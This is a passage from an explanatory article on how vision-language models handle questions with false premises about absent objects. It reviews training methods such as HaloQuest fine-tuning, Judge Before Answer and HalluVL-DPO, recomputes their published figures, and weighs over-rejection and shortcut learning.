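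The examples also do not show what caused the difference. All three absent objects resemble objects that are present, and the caption-trained model was better at seeing details. Starting from Qwen3.5-9B, caption training raised average accuracy on eight tests of fine perception from 61.1% to 71.6%, compared with 69.5% for the best question-based method. The model may have rejected the bicycle because it recognised the scooter, rather than because it had seen fewer presuppositions in training. A fair test would require asking all these models, and the original Qwen3.5-9B, several hundred questions about both unrelated and look-alike absent objects.

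### Adding false premises

A more direct remedy is to include false premises in the training data. Wang, Bingham and colleagues trained four open models on a mixture of HaloQuest and VQA v2, a large collection of ordinary questions about images. The table gives the share of replies that people judged correct before and after this training.

| Model | False premises | Difficult questions about visible details |
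|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-8B | 5.0% → 33.0% | 26.8% → 38.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B | 1.0% → 21.1% | 29.0% → 37.2% |
| MiniGPT4-7B | 13.2% → 23.8% | 26.5% → 32.2% |
| MiniGPT4-13B | 16.2% → 33.0% | 10.4% → 31.2% |

The figures in the last column didn't fall, as they would have if the models had learned to reject everything. Accuracy on VQA v2 was 0 to 0.7 points higher than after training on VQA v2 alone.

The training also improved MiniGPT4's answers to POPE's direct questions. Wang, Bingham and colleagues report accuracy and F1 scores for the version of POPE with randomly chosen absent objects. Assuming the usual equal numbers of present and absent objects, we estimate from these scores that the share of absent objects the model reported as present fell from about 32% to 15%, while the share of present objects it recognised stayed at about 75%. This is good evidence that the model had learned more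 than how to reply to one type of question, although most false premises in HaloQuest still misled it.

### Judge Before Answer

HaloQuest relied on people to write and check many of its questions. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, automated the process and covered a wider range of false premises, which they sort into three levels with thirteen subtypes:

| Level | What the premise is about |
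|---|---|
| Perceptual | Existence of an object, visual attributes, number, state, written text, meaning of a symbol |
| Cognitive | Position, interaction, part and whole, emotion, type of scene |
| Reasoning | Logical relations, common sense |

Only one of the thirteen, existence, concerns absent objects like our chair. To make a question, the pipeline goes through three steps:

1. A VLM (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) looks for a premise of a given subtype in an image, such as the presence of a dog.
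2. The same VLM writes a short caption that includes this premise.
3. A language model (Qwen3-32B) replaces the premise with a false one, such as the presence of a cat, and writes a question that states it but asks about something else. For the true-premise control, it keeps the original premise.

The language model in the last step is given the caption but not the image. If the image contains a cat that the caption left out, the premise intended to be false is true.

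Li, Fang and colleagues report three measures, of which the main one is "false premise coverage". Their formula for it doesn't match their description, but the published figures fit together if it is simply the share of all questions that a model classifies correctly. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this share is 75.9%. The model is right about 84.0% of the premises it calls false and 70.9% of those it calls true. If q is the share of premises that it calls false, then

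75.9 = 84.0 × q + 70.9 × (1 − q)

so q is about 38%. The same figures imply that half of all the premises are actually false, and the calculation gives the same half for every model in the paper, which supports this reading. It also lets us recover the rejection rates, which are approximate because of rounding:

| Model | Accuracy | Rejects false premises | Rejects true premises |
|---|---|---|---|
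| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.4% | 32% | 7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 65.9% | 50% | 19% |
| InternVL3-8B | 72.0% | 54% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 64% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training | 79.5% | 70% | 11% |

LLaVA-1.5 rejected about half of the false premises here, but only 6% of those in HalluScope. Either these premises are easier to spot because the questions state them openly, or the instructions encouraged the models to look for them. All four untrained models did best at the reasoning level, perhaps because a premise that contradicts common sense can sound wrong even without the picture.

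The last row of the table shows the effect of the paper's training method. Qwen2.5-VL-7B first learned from written examples that analyse the premise before answering. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which it wrote a group of replies to each question and received rewards for the format, the answer and the quality of the reasoning, with a language model judging the reasoning. Each reply counts relative to its group:

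relative reward = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of four replies rejects a false premise and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the formula gives the rejection a score of +1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four accept the premise and earn the same reward, they all score 0, so none is favored. A model that never rejects premises therefore needs examples of rejection before this kind of learning can help it.

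Training raised the rejection of false premises by about six points without increasing the rejection of true ones, so the model became slightly better at telling the two apart. The paper gives an uncertainty of 0.03 to 0.04 for these accuracies. If this reflects the number of test questions, it must mean three to four percentage points, because an uncertainty of a few hundredths of a point would require millions of questions. Li, Fang and colleagues tested the trained model only on their own dataset, where the same pipeline wrote the training and test questions, so the model may have learned to recognise how Qwen3-32B words a false premise.

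### A robot that refuses

Accepting a false premise has different consequences when the model controls a robot. *Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and an instruction and produces movements. The study used nine simulated tasks, such as closing a jar or opening a drawer, with 25 trials each. In each trial, the robot received an ordinary instruction and one that mentioned an absent object.

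Some of these objects were plausible. When told to close a safe in the jar task, the robot should reply that it sees no safe and ask whether the user means the jar. Others were absurd, as in "open the top elephant", and the robot should say that it can't find the object, then stop. About 20% of the training episodes contained an absurd instruction, and about 65% contained plausible but false instructions in a tenth of their steps.

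| | Trained with false premises | Original method |
|---|---|---|
| Detects plausible absent objects | 100% | 0% |
| Detects absurd absent objects | 95.6% | 0% |
| Completes ordinary instructions | 42.7% | 38.7% |

The text of the paper gives 97.8% for absurd objects, but the results for the nine tasks average 95.6%. The text also describes a slight drop on ordinary instructions, but the paper's figures show a rise of four points. Each figure is uncertain by about eight points, so there is no clear change. Performance on ordinary instructions is also low enough that some over-rejection could go unnoticed, since a trial may fail because of either a clumsy movement or a needless refusal.

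The original method's scores of zero are weak evidence about what it could perceive, because its training data contained only instructions to carry out. The near-perfect detection rates may also depend less on the camera image than they seem to. No task involves an elephant, so a model could reject an instruction that mentions one from the word alone. A safe does appear in one task, but there the robot has to put money in it, so "close the safe" is an unusual combination of words that a model could learn to reject without using the image. Hsieh and colleagues could test this by replacing the camera image with a blank one, or by showing a scene with both a jar and a safe and asking the robot to close the safe.

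### HalluVL-DPO

Khayatan and colleagues' HalluVL-DPO trains a model on *preference pairs*, each with an image, an instruction, a better reply and a worse one. To make a pair, they added a hint about which objects were present to the instruction. A correct hint led the model to write a grounded reply, and a false hint led it to write a hallucinated one. In training, the model saw both replies without the hint.

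They started with about 27,000 computer-generated images and trained each model on 20,000 pairs. About a sixth of the pairs came from questions that presuppose an absent object, and a third from questions that presuppose a present one. The rest came from direct existence questions and requests for descriptions.

The method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the model during training with a frozen copy of the original. Let r(better) be the logarithm of how many times more likely the better reply has become since training began, and r(worse) the same for the worse reply. The loss for a pair is

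loss = −w × log σ(β × [r(better) − r(worse)])

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, as it did in the linear probes, and β is 0.1. At the start both r values are zero, so the loss is 0.69 × w. If the better reply becomes 100 times as likely and the worse one 100 times less likely, the loss falls to about 0.33 × w.

Khayatan and colleagues added the weight w. A language model gives each pair of replies a score of 1 if they mean nearly the same thing, 2 if they differ in detail, and 3 if one mentions an object that the other doesn't. They then divide the score by the average for that type of question. A pair in which one reply says there is no chair and the other describes one therefore counts for more than a pair in which both describe a chair.

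The table shows the results before and after weighted training. The HalluScope figures are averages over its two subsets.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HalluScope: direct, present | 94.9% → 84.3% | 93.3% → 92.0% |
| HalluScope: direct, unrelated absent | 89.2% → 95.2% | 96.6% → 96.4% |
| HalluScope: direct, expected absent | 58.5% → 81.3% | 85.3% → 84.8% |
| HalluScope: presupposing, expected absent | 5.9% → 84.7% | 58.0% → 82.8% |
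| CP-Bench: rejects false premises | 0.5% → 73.5% | 19.2% → 75.0% |
| CP-Bench: accepts true premises | 100% → 72.4% | 88.0% → 69.6% |

After training, both models rejected far more false premises, but they also denied many more objects that were present. Qwen2-VL's rejection rate on CP-Bench rose from 19% to 75% for false premises and from 12% to 30% for true ones. Its sensitivity, d', rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, so it had become better at distinguishing false premises from true ones, as well as more inclined to reject premises in general.

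Whether users would benefit from the training depends on how often their questions have false premises. If 13% did, Qwen2-VL would handle the premise correctly in 79% of cases before training and 70% after. For LLaVA, the figure would fall from 87% to 73%. The trained models do better only where false premises are much more common, as in a benchmark made up entirely of such questions. With the same accuracy on each type of question, Qwen2-VL would perform equally well before and after training if about a quarter of the questions had false premises.

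The choice of examples also affects this balance. Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA on either 9,000 pairs with a score of 2 or 9,000 with a score of 3. The high-contrast pairs led to more premise rejection (81% versus 64%) but worse recognition of present objects (75% versus 88%). They explain that the better reply was negative in more of the high-contrast pairs. The formula for π predicts this effect, since a model that sees more rejections in training needs less evidence to reject.

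### Learned rejection phrases

A model could raise its score on these benchmarks by learning to answer detailed questions about objects with "There is no ... in the image". That answer would be correct whenever the object was absent, even if the model hadn't checked the image.

Khayatan and colleagues, for example, trained LLaVA for comparison on the data mix described in *Antidote*, using settings they had tuned themselves. The resulting model rejected expected objects in 81.8% of HalluScope's presupposing questions but in only 53.9% of the direct ones. On at least 27.9% of the images (81.8 − 53.9), it must therefore have said the object was there when asked directly but denied this when the question presupposed the object. This is the opposite of the reversals described earlier. Presupposing an object should make it harder to deny, so the training had probably tied rejection to the form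 of the question.

HalluScope's lenient judge may have contributed to this gap, but lenient scoring alone can't explain the 81.8% score, because LLaVA scored only 5.9% with the same judge before training.

HalluVL-DPO produced a much smaller gap of this kind in LLaVA, at least 3.4% of images, and none visible in the averages for Qwen2-VL. But the training may have made Qwen2-VL more likely to reject what a question presupposes, even when it is true. Afterwards, the model recognised present objects almost as well as before when asked directly, yet accepted true premises 18 points less often. The two figures come from different benchmarks, so the images may account for part of the difference.

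The training could encourage such a habit. GPT-5 mini wrote the presupposing questions for both the training data and HalluScope, so they may share a recognisable style. And when Khayatan and colleagues left out one type of preference pair at a time, performance fell mostly on benchmarks with similar questions. An exception was the pairs in which both replies accept a real object but one gives it the wrong attribute. Leaving these out lowered scores on all the benchmarks, perhaps because a model can't learn to choose between two colours from the wording of the question.

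Training on descriptions can teach a model something the researchers did not intend. In one version of the data for Qwen2-VL, the better descriptions were about half as long as the worse ones. A model trained only on these pairs wrote captions that were more than 70% shorter. It hallucinated less, but it also described less of the picture, so Khayatan and colleagues made new pairs with replies of similar length.

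The control suggested earlier, asking a model the same question about an image of a kitchen with a chair and a copy without it, would provide the best evidence that the model isn't just repeating a learned phrase. If a model rejects the chair in 75% of the kitchens without one and 5% of those with one, the difference must come from the images. CP-Bench provides weaker evidence because its true and false premises appear in different questions, and the wording may reveal which premises are false, as it often did in the film-clip test.

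Testing with identical questions would still not show whether the skill extends beyond the kind of question used in training. The tester should therefore keep some forms out of the training data, such as two-way questions about position or instructions like "Describe the scratches on the chair". The test should also include look-alikes and questions written by a different author. The tester can also ask what is there instead. If a model says there is no chair and then correctly mentions the low stool, it has done more than repeat a stock phrase.

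The same evidence is needed for frontier models, whose developers can train on similar questions long before outsiders test the models. A developer who reports a rejection rate as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro's in the film-clip test should also give the figure for true premises and state whether the training data included questions of the same form.
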